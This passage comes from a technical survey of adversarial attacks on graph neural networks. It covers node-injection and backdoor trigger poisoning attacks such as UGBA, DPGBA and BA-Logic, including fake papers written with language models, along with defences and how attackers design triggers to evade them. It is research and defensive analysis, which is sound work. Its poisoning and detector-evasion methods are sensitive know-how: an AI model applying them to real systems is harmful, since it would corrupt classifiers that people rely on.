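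Query access also allows attacks on a whole test set. In *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) start each injected node as a copy of its victim. They then move a fixed number of its features to the opposite end of the allowed range, keeping a change only if it helps the attack according to the model's scores. Over time the method learns which features tend to work. Each new node links to the victim and some of the victim's neighbours.

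When the injected nodes amounted to 5% of the graph, the average accuracy of three undefended models was 81.5% on Cora and 77.8% on OGB-arxiv. These accuracies are probably relative to the nodes that each model classified correctly before the attack, since ordinary GCNs reach only about 72% on OGB-arxiv without an attack. If so, the attack changed about a fifth of the correct predictions. The injected nodes began as copies of the target nodes, so an injected node doesn't have to resemble a typical member of another class to change a prediction.

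### Features that must come from real text

In most of these experiments, the attacker writes numbers straight into the feature matrix. Someone attacking a real citation network would have to upload a paper, and the model's owner would turn its text into features. The attacker would then have to find a text whose features satisfy the attack's algebraic conditions.

Lei and colleagues tested this with three-layer GCNs trained on clean versions of Cora, Citeseer and PubMed. The attacker sees the whole graph and all labels except those of the test nodes, and wants to lower accuracy on the test set. On Cora, the attacker may add 60 papers with up to 20 links each, or about one and a half links per test paper. The GCN's input for each paper is either a list of which of 500 words it contains or a dense vector from GTR, a pretrained language model that turns text into unit-length vectors.

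The fixed length alone limits the attacker. In the one-layer example with three old neighbours, an exact match needed the feature vector (−2.75, 3.16), which has length 4.2. The most damaging vector of length 1 is (−0.71, 0.71), and one node with those features leaves the margin of y negative. Two such nodes would make it positive, but only if some text had that vector.

The first of the three attacks optimises the vectors, then uses a program to find text that would produce them. Used directly, such vectors cut accuracy on Cora from 87.2% to 31.1%. Converting them to text lost most of the effect, because the new text's vector had an average cosine similarity of only 0.14 to the intended one. Adding a term that keeps the vectors close to those of real papers raised the similarity to 0.67, but the text was still gibberish.

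The second attack uses a language model, GPT-3.5, to write suitable papers. Lei and colleagues prompted it for papers unlike their neighbours, papers on unrelated subjects such as sport, and papers that mix every topic in the graph. The text was fluent but did little damage.

The third attack is the closest to the method of Chen, Peng and colleagues. It uses gradients to choose a limited set of words and has a language model write an abstract containing them. With an open model, the attacker can also block words that should be absent. When each fake paper used about as many vocabulary words as an average real one, the Llama 3 model included 93% of the chosen words, and the text was almost as harmful as the ideal word list. Asking for more words eventually backfired. When the list covered a fifth of the vocabulary, the model used only about half of the listed words.

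| Attack on Cora | What the GCN reads | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised vectors, no text | GTR vectors | 87.2% | 31.1% |
| Vectors converted to text | GTR vectors | 87.2% | 65.7% |
| Text from prompts alone | GTR vectors | 87.2% | 80.8% |
| Text written around chosen words | Word list | 86.5% | 35.3% |
| The same text | GTR vectors | 87.2% | 83.8% |

The last two rows matter most for an attacker. The same fake papers that sharply lowered the accuracy of a GCN using word lists barely affected one using GTR vectors. Other ways of placing the links transferred better, but even the most damaging of them left accuracy at 76.9% with Llama features. An attack designed for one set of features therefore depends on the model's owner using similar ones, and the owner can choose them after the fake papers are in the graph.

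The owner can also ignore the graph and classify the target paper from its text alone, which injected neighbours cannot affect. A language model that did this classified 89.8% of a PubMed sample correctly but only 67.9% on Cora, where the owner would lose much of the benefit of the citations.

Real text does make layer normalisation a weaker defence, because layer normalisation works partly by removing extreme feature values, which real text doesn't produce. In one of the Citeseer tests with chosen words, adding layer normalisation raised accuracy under attack only from 47.5% to 52.3%.

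In *Navigating the Black Box* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the attacker knows less than in earlier work and has labels for only a small set of nodes that the victim did not train on. The paper shows that two existing attacks, including the chosen-word attack of Lei and colleagues, become much less successful when the surrogate and victim are trained on different data. Its own method relies less on a surrogate. A language model writes several texts on the graph's general topic, and the attacker keeps the one least similar to the target and its most important neighbours.

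In a preliminary test that only copied text from existing nodes, the attack succeeded more often as the copied text became less similar to the target's surroundings. The full method reportedly beat four other attacks on two graphs of Amazon products. Dissimilarity is a useful guide for an attacker who will accept any wrong class, but not for one who wants a particular class.

### What a fixed model leaves open

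Fixing the weights shows that the added nodes caused the change, but not that they worked by imitating a clean node. The main results are success rates and accuracies, which don't measure how close u's representation comes to that of a clean node in class y. A small positive margin is enough for a success. Lan and Yuan do plot one target moving from its own cluster into another class's. They used t-SNE, which flattens many dimensions into two and can distort distances, so the plot illustrates imitation but doesn't measure it.

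Despite the high success rates, the evidence for steering a node to a chosen class is also limited to GCNs whose weights the attacker had or could approximate with a surrogate trained on the same data. Tests on other architectures, tests with query access and tests with real text all counted any wrong class as a success. An attacker who wants a particular class may have to cross a more distant decision boundary than these tests required.

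These experiments also don't cover what happens if the owner later retrains the model with the injected nodes still in the graph. In the linear model, an exact match would survive retraining, but a narrow margin might not. Ma and colleagues do include their injected nodes in the training data, with text and links chosen by an evolutionary search. But these nodes can mislead the model by changing both what it learns and the neighbour sum, and the final error rate doesn't separate the two effects.

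## Experiments with triggers planted in the training data

In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons some training nodes with triggers, which influences the model's weights as well as its input. Success rates are often above 90%, but they are harder to interpret than those of evasion attacks because a trigger can succeed for two reasons. It may resemble the surroundings of a real class-y node closely enough to mislead even a model trained on clean data. Or the model may have learned a link between the trigger and class y from the poisoned nodes. Researchers call this link a shortcut.

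### How a model learns a trigger

In the linearised GCN, an injected node w adds a · x_w · (W_y − W_k) to the margin of y over a rival class k, where a is the node's influence weight. An evasion attacker has to choose x_w for a fixed W, while poisoned training also changes W so that x_w adds more to the margin.

Suppose there are two classes, and w has the value s in a feature that no clean node uses and zeros elsewhere. Suppose also that the clean model gives this feature no weight, so that w's features have no effect on the scores. The owner now trains on one poisoned node with the label y, to which the model so far gives y a probability of p_y. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η raises y's weight for the feature by η · a · s · (1 − p_y) and lowers the other class's weight by the same amount. If the attacker then attaches w to another node with the same influence weight,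 w raises the margin of y there by

2η · a² · s² · (1 − p_y).

The contributions of similar poisoned nodes add up, so the attacker can strengthen the shortcut by poisoning more nodes. Using larger feature values also strengthens it, as does poisoning nodes that the model would otherwise confidently put in another class, since p_y is then small. The formula covers only the first step, because p_y rises as the model learns, but experiments show all three effects.

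The effect of the number of poisoned nodes is clearest with random triggers. SBA, an early attack, attaches the same randomly wired subgraph to every poisoned node. The subgraph's features come from randomly chosen real nodes in one version and from a bell curve fitted to the data in another. Dai and colleagues tested both versions on OGB-arxiv with three-node triggers, alongside GTA, an attack that designs its triggers. The attacked model was GraphSAGE, a GNN that keeps a node's own vector separate from its neighbours' vectors.

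| Poisoned nodes | Random trigger, features from real nodes | Random trigger, features from a bell curve | GTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.06% | 0.08% | 37.4% |
| 240 | 1.7% | 18.1% | 62.4% |
| 400 | 10.8% | 32.1% | 72.4% |
| 800 | 34.5% | 54.3% | 82.7% |
| 2,400 | 75.5% | 85.9% | 94.8% |

With 80 poisoned nodes the random triggers almost never work, so they don't usefully resemble class y. Their success with 2,400 must therefore come almost entirely from training. The same paper elsewhere gives 61% and 71% for what seem to be the same two experiments, but these figures support the same conclusion. An attacker would need a lot of access to poison 2,400 nodes, which is roughly one for every six or seven honestly labelled ones.

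### Training a trigger generator

GTA, which Xi, Pang, Ji and Wang published in 2021, needs fewer poisoned nodes because it trains a small neural network, the trigger generator, to produce a different trigger for each node. The difficulty is that a good trigger depends on the victim's weights, which in turn depend on the triggers in the training data. Attackers handle this with a two-level optimisation:

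```
outer:  choose the generator to minimise
        the loss for class y on many nodes with triggers attached,
        using the surrogate's trained weights

inner:  choose the surrogate's weights to minimise
        the loss on clean labelled nodes with their own labels
        + the loss on poisoned nodes with triggers and label y
```

Solving this exactly would mean retraining the surrogate after every small change to the generator. UGBA, the attack that Dai and colleagues propose, instead updates the surrogate five times with the generator fixed, then updates the generator once with the surrogate fixed, and repeats.

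When UGBA updates the generator, it ignores how a changed trigger would alter the surrogate's weights, so each update is a step of an evasion attack on a surrogate that is already partly backdoored. The surrogate then trains on the new triggers and responds to them more strongly. This procedure can produce both resemblance and a learned shortcut, and a high final success rate doesn't show how much each contributed.

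### How UGBA works with few poisoned nodes

GTA poisons randomly chosen nodes and doesn't constrain what its triggers look like. UGBA changes both in order to work with fewer poisoned nodes and make the triggers harder to notice.

To choose the nodes, the attacker trains a GCN on the clean graph and uses it to compute representations of the unlabelled nodes. For each class other than y, they group the representations into clusters and look for nodes near the centre of each cluster. The idea is that if the trigger works on typical nodes, it should also work on others like them. Each candidate gets the score

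distance from the cluster's centre + λ · degree,

where λ sets how much the degree counts. The degree matters because a false label on a well-connected node can also affect the model's predictions for its neighbours and lower clean accuracy. The paper says to select the nodes with the highest scores, but those would be untypical nodes with many links, so it presumably means the lowest.

The generator takes the features of a node u and outputs the features of up to three trigger nodes and the edges among them. Once trained, it takes about two milliseconds per target. It can't compute an exact match, because that also depends on u's neighbours and their degrees, which aren't in its input. Instead, it has to produce triggers that work in the neighbourhoods that nodes like u tend to have.

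The similarity constraint applies to the edge between u and the trigger and to every edge inside the trigger. If the cosine similarity of the two linked nodes falls below a threshold T, the generator incurs a penalty of T minus the similarity. Dai and colleagues set T to 0.8 on OGB-arxiv, where linked nodes tend to be more alike, and to 0.5 on the other three graphs.

Cosine similarity measures only direction, so the constraint doesn't limit the size of the features. In the one-layer example, u has features (1, 0), and a trigger node with features in the direction (0.5, 0.87) has a similarity of 0.5 to u at any length. If the trigger's feature vector is longer than about 7.5, one such node changes the prediction for u even in a clean linear model. With T = 0.8, no length would change the prediction in this two-feature example, though a real graph has many more directions to choose from.

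The table gives averages over three victim models (a GCN, a GAT and GraphSAGE), with five runs each. Both attacks used a GCN surrogate and triggers of at most three nodes. The GTA figures come from Dai and colleagues' own runs of that attack.

| Dataset | Poisoned nodes | ASR, GTA | ASR, UGBA | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, UGBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10 | 90.3% | 97.0% | 83.1% | 83.9% |
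| PubMed | 40 | 86.6% | 92.3% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Flickr | 80 | 88.6% | 97.4% | 46.4% | 46.1% |
| OGB-arxiv | 160 | 75.0% | 96.6% | 65.5% | 64.1% |

On PubMed, the paper's separate results for the three models average 97% for UGBA and 92% for GTA. These averages don't match the paper's summary, but UGBA is ahead in both. Its lead is largest on OGB-arxiv, where the poisoned nodes amount to only about 1% of the labelled ones. UGBA is also more consistent across victim models there, scoring at least 91% on each, while GTA ranges from 56% on GraphSAGE to 94% on the GAT.

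A single trigger node is often enough. On OGB-arxiv, UGBA succeeded on 83.0% of targets with a one-node trigger and 98.9% with a two-node trigger. Larger triggers did not raise the success rate further.

Some target nodes would have received class y even without a trigger. When Dai and colleagues used a defence that cuts off most triggers, GTA and the random triggers still scored 16–18% on Cora and about 22% on PubMed, but almost nothing on Flickr and OGB-arxiv. An attack with no effect would score roughly the same.

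### Triggers with ordinary features

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks*, found that GTA and UGBA both produce triggers whose features lie far from those of real nodes, so a standard outlier detector could remove them. They argue that a victim model memorises outliers more easily, so a generator without a suitable constraint learns to produce them. The formula for the first training step suggests why, since doubling the trigger's features quadruples the learned effect but doesn't change UGBA's cosine similarity.

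The DPGBA attack trains the trigger generator to fool a second network, the detector, which learns to tell trigger nodes from real ones. Real graphs contain outliers that the generator could imitate, so the attacker uses only typical nodes as the detector's real examples. To find these, the attacker trains a network to compress and reconstruct the clean graph, then leaves out nodes with unusually large reconstruction errors.

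This constraint alone made the attack less successful, so Zhang, Lin and colleagues added two goals for the surrogate's output vectors, which are the scores it computes just before the softmax. The output vectors of nodes with triggers should point in similar directions, and they should be closer in direction to those of labelled class-y nodes than to those of nodes in other classes. If a node's output vector points in exactly the same direction as that of a class-y node, the two nodes have the same highest-scoring class. DPGBA therefore trains for an approximate match in scores only.

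The printed loss for the second goal takes the logarithm of a ratio of cosine similarities, which is undefined if the ratio is negative. Losses of this type usually exponentiate the similarities first, and the implementation may do so too.

DPGBA also gives more weight to nodes on which the attack is still failing. It weights each node's loss by exp(−p), where p is the probability the surrogate currently gives class y for that node with its trigger attached.

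Zhang, Lin and colleagues used the same three victim architectures and the same limit of three trigger nodes as the UGBA experiments, but poisoned more nodes in the two larger graphs.

| Dataset | Poisoned nodes | ASR, GTA | ASR, UGBA | ASR, DPGBA | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, DPGBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10 | 91.6% | 95.1% | 96.7% | 83.9% | 83.6% |
| PubMed | 40 | 88.1% | 92.5% | 92.6% | 85.1% | 85.1% |
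| Flickr | 160 | 88.6% | 94.9% | 96.4% | 46.0% | 45.9% |
| OGB-arxiv | 565 | 92.5% | 98.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% | 65.6% |

Triggers can therefore have ordinary features and still work on more than nine targets in ten. But there was a trade-off on Flickr, where giving the detector more weight in the generator's training lowered the success rate and giving more weight to the goals for the output vectors raised it.

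The larger budget on OGB-arxiv helped the random triggers most. The version with features from real nodes averaged 0.7% with 160 poisoned nodes in the earlier experiments and 36.0% with 565.

### Poisoning without changing labels

So far the attacker has been able to assign false labels. If experts label the data or the owner stores the labels securely, the attacker may only be able to attach triggers to training nodes that really belong to class y. In this clean-label setting, the model can already classify the poisoned nodes from their own features and neighbours, so learning the trigger does little to reduce the training loss.

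If a clean model gives class y a probability of 5% for a mislabelled node, the factor 1 − p_y is 0.95. For a typical class-y node with a probability of 95%, the factor is 0.05, so the first training step teaches the model 19 times less about the trigger than with the mislabelled node.

Zhang, Ma and Dai (2027), in *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, adapted GTA, UGBA and DPGBA to this setting by poisoning only nodes already labelled as class y. They also tested ERBA, an existing clean-label attack with random triggers. On PubMed with 100 poisoned nodes, ERBA succeeded on 22% of targets, GTA on 38%, DPGBA on 64% and UGBA on 71%. With 300 poisoned nodes, no attack's success rate rose by more than one percentage point.

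On all four graphs, ERBA scored about what an attack with no effect would score: 22% on PubMed, 18% on Cora, and almost zero on Flickr and OGB-arxiv. So in this setting the model seems to have learned nothing useful from random triggers.

Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures to the triggers' low importance. For each poisoned node in Cora, they identified the three nodes that mattered most to the model's prediction. Trigger nodes made up 12% of these for ERBA, 21% for GTA, 34% for DPGBA and 42% for UGBA. The shares were only slightly higher among the five most important nodes.

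### What Theorem 1 shows

Their Theorem 1 connects importance to success. Suppose m neighbours of u are important to its prediction and a share γ of them, less than half, are trigger nodes. The theorem states that the probability of u receiving class y is at most

exp(−m · (½ − γ)² · ‖Wμ_y − Wμ_old‖² / (2 · d · S² · ‖W‖²)).

Here μ_y and μ_old are the average features of class y and of u's own class, d is the number of features, S is the largest absolute value of any feature, and ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector.

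The factor ½ − γ makes sense if every important neighbour has equal weight, the clean ones have features typical of u's class, and the triggers have features typical of y. On average, u's representation then lies a share γ of the way from its own class's centre to that of y. When γ is below one half, the representation is still on its own class's side of the midpoint, so the attack succeeds only if random variation in the features moves it across. This variation averages out more as the number of neighbours grows.

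The theorem assumes that each node's features are drawn independently from a distribution that depends on the node's class. Trigger nodes fit neither assumption, because the generator computes their features from u's and chooses them for their effect. In an earlier example, only one of u's four neighbours was injected, yet the attack was certain to succeed. The injected fake paper had six helpful words and outweighed u and its three real neighbours, which had two typical words each.

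The bound is also too weak to explain the measured success rates. On Cora, where features are 0 or 1, the squared distance between two class averages is at most d. Even at that maximum, the bound for three important neighbours is 69% when none of them is a trigger. With UGBA's trigger share of 42%, the bound rises to 99%, but the adapted UGBA succeeded on 68% of Cora targets. The derivation in the paper's appendix also multiplies the exponential by 2d, which would put the bound for three neighbours far above 100%.

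The theorem and the measurement also concern different nodes. Zhang and colleagues measured importance at poisoned training nodes, which belong to class y and whose clean neighbours mostly support that class. The theorem concerns targets from other classes, whose clean neighbours count against y. It therefore adds little to the importance figures, though they are still informative.

### Making the model depend on the trigger

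The attack that Zhang and colleagues propose, BA-Logic, changes which nodes the attacker poisons and what the generator aims for. To choose the nodes, the attacker trains a GCN on the clean graph and scores every labelled node of class y by

(1 − p_y) + the entropy of the predicted probabilities,

where the entropy is high when the model is unsure between several classes. They poison the nodes with the highest scores. These nodes fit their class poorly, so the model has more to gain from learning the trigger. For a class-y node with p_y = 0.5, the factor in the first training step is ten times as large as for one with p_y = 0.95.

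The second change is a new term in the generator's loss, which penalises the generator unless the total importance of the trigger nodes exceeds that of the clean nodes around u by at least a chosen margin. The importance of node j for u is the length of the gradient of u's class-y score with respect to j's features, which measures how strongly a small change in those features could affect the score. The loss also keeps a similarity constraint like UGBA's.

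In a linearised GCN, the generator could barely influence this measure, because it could do so only by changing the edges inside the trigger. The gradient is j's influence weight times W_y, so j's importance doesn't depend on any node's features. In the two-layer example, one injected node has a weight of 0.221 against 0.927 for all the clean nodes together, and changing its features would not alter either number. With ReLUs, the features also determine which hidden units are active, which changes the gradients. BA-Logic's new term therefore relies on the nonlinearity that the linear analysis leaves out.

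The table shows clean-label success rates against a GCN.

| Dataset | ERBA | GTA, adapted | UGBA, adapted | BA-Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 18.2% | 32.5% | 68.3% | 98.5% |
| PubMed | 22.2% | 38.8% | 71.2% | 96.8% |
| Flickr | 0.0% | 48.1% | 66.5% | 100.0% |
| OGB-arxiv | 0.0% | 37.2% | 69.7% | 98.0% |

Clean accuracy stayed within one percentage point of an unattacked GCN's. BA-Logic also succeeded on at least 94% of targets when the victim was a GAT or a GIN, which sums the vectors of a node's neighbours without averaging them. On a graph of 2.4 million products, where the surrogate and victim were both five-layer GCNs, its success rate was still 87% and clean accuracy was 79%.

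Most of the improvement seems to come from the generator. When Zhang and colleagues gave the other attacks BA-Logic's choice of nodes, UGBA's average success on Cora rose only from 68.3% to 68.9%. ECGBA, a clean-label attack with a one-node trigger, rose from about 35% to 57% but remained far behind BA-Logic.

The attack also works on graphs where linked nodes often belong to different classes. On four such graphs, BA-Logic succeeded on 96–99% of targets against a GCN. In these graphs, a node of class y may have few neighbours of the same class, so a trigger doesn't have to look like a group of class-y nodes to work.

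### Telling resemblance from a learned shortcut

The most direct way to separate the two causes would be to test a model trained on clean data on the same targets with the same triggers attached. Any success there would come from resemblance, and any additional success in the poisoned model would come from what it learned from the planted triggers. The success rates above for UGBA, DPGBA and BA-Logic come from models trained on poisoned graphs, so the evidence on this point is indirect.

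Triggers made with a GCN surrogate also work against other architectures, but every victim trains on the triggers, so it can learn its own shortcut. This success therefore isn't evidence that the triggers exploit something the models have in common, as it would be in an evasion attack.

Dai and colleagues also compared UGBA with two attacks that inject nodes only after training. Against models with built-in defences on Flickr and OGB-arxiv, those attacks scored 42–79% and UGBA scored 94–100%. This shows an advantage for poisoning, but the attacks injected different nodes, so the comparison doesn't show how well UGBA's own triggers would work on a model trained on clean data.

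The clean-label results on PubMed are more informative. If a trigger works only by resemblance, it should succeed equally often however many nodes the attacker poisons, even with none. The adapted UGBA came close to this pattern, with success rates of 71.1%, 71.4% and 71.5% for 100, 200 and 300 poisoned nodes. By contrast, the random triggers used with false labels on OGB-arxiv kept improving up to 2,400 poisoned nodes.

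However, the model may have learned all it could from the first 100 nodes. In tests with 10 to 50 poisoned nodes on Cora and PubMed, Zhang and colleagues found that adding poisoned nodes helped more when there were few of them. This suggests that the model did learn part of the association, so resemblance probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the 22% baseline and 71%.

Attacks with several target classes provide stronger evidence of learning. In *Attack by Yourself*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave UGBA a separate generator for each target class on Flickr, so that the attacker could choose the class by choosing the trigger. The success rate fell steeply as they added classes.

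| Target classes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 99.7% | 98.1% | 65.5% | 49.2% | 34.6% | 29.9% | 24.7% |

Adding new triggers must have made the old ones less effective, although some classes may also be harder to reach. If the first two classes had stayed at 98.1%, they alone would have contributed 28 percentage points to an equally weighted average over seven classes, more than the actual average of 24.7%. This wouldn't happen on a fixed clean model, because the attacker could design the triggers for each class separately. Here, all the generators depend on the same surrogate, and the victim model has to learn all the associations at once.

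Li and colleagues blame the generators, which have few parameters and don't account for how different subgraphs affect different classes. Their own attack, EUMC, uses pieces of the original graph as triggers. The attacker samples hundreds of small subgraphs, attaches each one to a set of representative nodes, and measures how the class probabilities change in a two-layer GCN trained on clean data. They keep the subgraphs with the most influence, assign each to a target class according to these changes, and then poison the training data. EUMC selects triggers that already resemble the target class and uses training to strengthen their effect. Because the attacker already runs every candidate through a clean model, they could also count, before any poisoning, how many predictions change to the target class.

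## Measuring and removing injected nodes

A defender who can recognise injected nodes can cut the links to them, which should restore the target's original prediction. Cutting the links before training also helps show whether an attack works by resemblance or depends on a learned shortcut. Both uses require a measurable difference between injected and ordinary nodes.

### How optimisation makes an injected node unlike its target

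In the one-layer example, u has features (1, 0), and the injected node that gives an exact match has features (−2.75, 3.16). Their cosine similarity is −0.66, while u and its old neighbours have a similarity of 1. The injected node has to cancel the features u and its neighbours share, so its feature vector points away from theirs.

Chen and colleagues prove a related result when comparing injection with modification. They start with an injected node whose features copy the effect of an added edge, then improve those features by gradient steps. No step increases the node's similarity to the target.

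The proof covers two classes, whose members have features (1, −1) and (−1, 1). In one layer, the injected node's features point in exactly the opposite direction to u's from the start, so the similarity is already −1 and cannot fall. With seven classes and features of the same design, the similarity starts at −0.17. It falls to −0.44 if the features must stay within their original range and each one counts only towards its own class. It falls because this attacker accepts any wrong class and so raises the scores of all six. An attacker who wants only class y would give the node the features of an ordinary class-y node, leaving the similarity at −0.17.

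Their Theorem 2 states that injection does no more harm than adding edges if the defender cuts every edge whose similarity is at or below the lowest found among the clean graph's edges. The theorem assumes a linearised GNN and noise-free features that reveal each node's class. With such features, all edges between classes have the same similarity. If the clean graph contains even one of them, the rule removes them all, including the attacker's. The theorem then holds for the target because neither attack reaches it.

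With noisier features, both the injected node and the added edge might pass the test, and injection could again do more harm. The proof excludes this case as unlikely, but it could arise in a citation network with word-count features, where some linked papers may share no words. The lowest similarity between linked papers is then zero, so a fake paper that shares a single word with its target keeps its link.

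Similarity-based defences still worked well against attacks not designed to evade them. Chen and colleagues tested GNNGuard, which gives less weight to dissimilar neighbours and cuts the most dissimilar ones. Its accuracy averaged 65.0% over all their attacks on Cora, compared with 36.6% for a GCN.

They then changed the attack to use a harmonious adversarial objective, which subtracts λ times the average homophily of the injected nodes from the loss the attacker minimises. A node's homophily here is the cosine similarity between its features and the weighted sum of its neighbours' features. The table gives the accuracy of the best similarity-based defence under one of their attacks, which succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class.

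| Dataset | No attack | Attack | Attack with the homophily term | Ordinary neural network, no graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 85.7% | 83.1% | 42.2% | 61.8% |
| Citeseer | 74.9% | 74.7% | 61.1% | 65.6% |
| Computers | 93.2% | 86.0% | 80.9% | 84.1% |
| OGB-arxiv | 70.8% | 67.0% | 45.6% | 52.5% |

With the extra term, the attack reduced the accuracy of the best of these defences below that of a network that ignores the graph on all four datasets. Defences strengthened with layer normalisation or training on attacked examples did better, and the best of them kept 76.9% accuracy on Cora and 64.3% on OGB-arxiv. However, a larger λ weakens the attack against an undefended GCN.

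### Homophily in poisoned graphs

Pan and Chen made similar measurements on graphs with planted triggers. They used cosine similarity to compare each node's features with the aggregated features of its neighbours, and reported averages for clean nodes, poisoned nodes and trigger nodes.

| Nodes | Cora | PubMed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| GTA, poisoned nodes | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
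| GTA, triggers | −0.12 | −0.05 | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| UGBA, poisoned nodes | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| UGBA, triggers | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| DPGBA, poisoned nodes | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| DPGBA, triggers | 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0.09 |

GTA does not constrain the similarity between linked nodes, and its triggers stand out on every graph. UGBA penalises links between dissimilar nodes, and its triggers are almost as homophilous as clean nodes. DPGBA makes each trigger resemble a real node, but not necessarily one that would cite the target, so its triggers still fit their surroundings poorly.

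Attacked nodes have lower average scores than clean ones in every column, but on Cora the gap between UGBA's triggers and clean nodes is only 0.02. Individual clean nodes probably vary by much more than that, in which case a simple threshold would either miss most of the triggers or flag many genuine papers.

In Theorem 1, Pan and Chen state that under any effective backdoor attack, poisoned nodes have lower expected homophily than clean ones. The proof's assumptions nearly imply this result by themselves. One assumption is that clean nodes have at least the average homophily of the whole graph. If every node is either clean or poisoned, it follows that poisoned nodes have, on average, no higher homophily than clean ones. For attacks that add subgraphs, the proof also assumes that the attack lowers the target's homophily.

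An effective attack can raise the homophily of u. Suppose u contains four neutral words, which don't indicate its class, and one word typical of its old class, while each of its three neighbours contains only the typical word. The homophily of u is then 0.45. The attacker links u to a fake paper that contains the four neutral words and three words typical of y. With the degrees of the one-layer example, y now scores 0.95 and the old class 0.87, so the attack succeeds, and the homophily of u rises to 0.78. The fake paper's similarity to u is 0.68, against 0.45 for each genuine neighbour, so a defender who cuts edges between the least similar papers would remove the genuine ones first.

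Low homophily is therefore a common by-product of the attacks in the table, and an attacker who plans for the test can avoid it.

### Triggers that resemble each other

GTA, UGBA and DPGBA all use a generator that is supposed to tailor each trigger to its target. Liu and colleagues tested this by computing the average cosine similarity between each trigger node attached to a target and all the other such nodes. On Cora, almost all the triggers from GTA and DPGBA had the same features. UGBA's triggers varied more but were still much more alike than clean nodes. The triggers' links were also alike. On PubMed, every attached trigger node had degree 1 under GTA and UGBA and degree 3 under DPGBA.

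In the linear model, one trigger can give many targets a positive margin, which may be why the generator varies its output so little. An exact match would require more varied triggers, because if two targets come from different classes and c from a third, their triggers have to cancel different features. With the numbers from the one-layer example, the two triggers would be (−2.75, 0, 3.16) and (0, −2.75, 3.16), whose similarity is only 0.57. The near-identical triggers on Cora therefore suggest that GTA and DPGBA learned one direction that favours y, rather than reproducing a particular clean node for each target.

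### Three ways to find triggers

Prune, which Dai and colleagues proposed alongside UGBA, cuts edges between nodes with low cosine similarity. OD, from the paper that introduced DPGBA, trains a network to compress and reconstruct the graph, then isolates the nodes with the largest reconstruction errors.

RIGBD, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues published in 2025, identifies poisoned nodes instead of triggers. It drops edges at random, runs the model many times and measures how much each node's prediction varies. In the one-layer example with a trigger at (0, 2.8), dropping the trigger's edge returns u to its old class, while dropping any one of the other three edges leaves it in class y. RIGBD flags nodes with unstable predictions, infers the target class from their labels, and trains the model to be less confident that those nodes belong to that class.

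Pan and Chen ran all three against the same attacks, together with their own defence, CoGBD. The table gives the ASR that remained.

| Defence | GTA, Cora | UGBA, Cora | DPGBA, Cora | GTA, OGB-arxiv | UGBA, OGB-arxiv | DPGBA, OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 99.6% | 96.6% | 92.7% | 99.1% | 96.8% |
| Prune | 20.6% | 97.3% | 20.8% | 0.1% | 92.7% | 0.2% |
| OD | 59.6% | 0.0% | 94.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 96.9% |
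| RIGBD | 9.7% | 13.2% | 12.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CoGBD | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 0.1% |

Prune fails against UGBA, whose triggers resemble their targets, and OD fails against DPGBA, whose triggers resemble real nodes. In each case, the attacker designed the triggers to pass that test. RIGBD instead tests how the trigger affects the prediction, and an attacker can't remove that effect without losing the attack. But RIGBD works only if the attack adds an edge it can drop. SPEAR changes the target's own features and adds no edges, and its attack success rate against RIGBD was still 62–100%.

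Liu and colleagues point out that OD is also weak when the attacker plants many near-identical triggers, because the network learns to reconstruct them with little error. In their tests, OD found none of DPGBA's triggers on any of six graphs.

Prune, by contrast, flags too many clean nodes. Against GTA on Cora, it found every trigger, but only 0.86% of the nodes it flagged were triggers. Since the graph contained ten triggers, Prune flagged about 1,160 nodes, roughly half the training graph. Clean accuracy was still 82.2%, compared with 84.4% for Liu and colleagues' own defence.

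### Removing triggers as a test of the mechanism

Liu and colleagues used OD only during training, so the triggers were still attached to their targets at test time. On five graphs, OD had flagged every trigger node attached to a poisoned node under the GTA and UGBA attacks. The models should therefore not have learned the trigger, and any remaining attack success should come from the trigger's effect on an ordinary model.

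| Dataset | ASR after removal, GTA | ASR after removal, UGBA |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Citeseer | 81.9% | 0.0% |
| PubMed | 97.2% | 15.5% |
| Flickr | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OGB-arxiv | 0.4% | 15.5% |

GTA's triggers appear to work as an evasion attack on the three small citation networks but to depend on a learned shortcut on the two larger graphs. GTA doesn't limit the features of its trigger nodes, so the triggers may succeed on the small graphs by outweighing the chosen node's original neighbours rather than by resembling class y.

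The figures need some caution. On a sixth graph, Physics, the ASR fell from 100% to 0% even though OD found none of UGBA's triggers, so removal can't explain the drop. Pan and Chen's runs agree about GTA, with an ASR after OD of 59.6% on Cora, 40.0% on PubMed and 0% on the larger graphs. But they contradict the result for UGBA on Cora, where Pan and Chen measured an ASR of 0% after OD and Liu and colleagues measured 100%.

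The evidence that UGBA depends on training is stronger for OGB-arxiv. In one of Pan and Chen's tests, CoGBD flagged only 1% of the nodes, including all of UGBA's triggers but none of the poisoned nodes, which kept their false labels. (One per cent is fewer than the 1,695 nodes that UGBA injected, so the count presumably covers only the node attached to each target.) CoGBD then cut the triggers' edges in the training graph, so the model never saw triggers attached to nodes labelled y. It did not respond to them, and the ASR was 0.00%.

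### Why cleaning the training data may not be enough

Cleaning the training data, however thoroughly, does not stop an attack that works by making a node's neighbourhood look typical of a class. A model trained only on genuine papers still learns what such neighbourhoods look like, and a trigger can add one to the chosen node.

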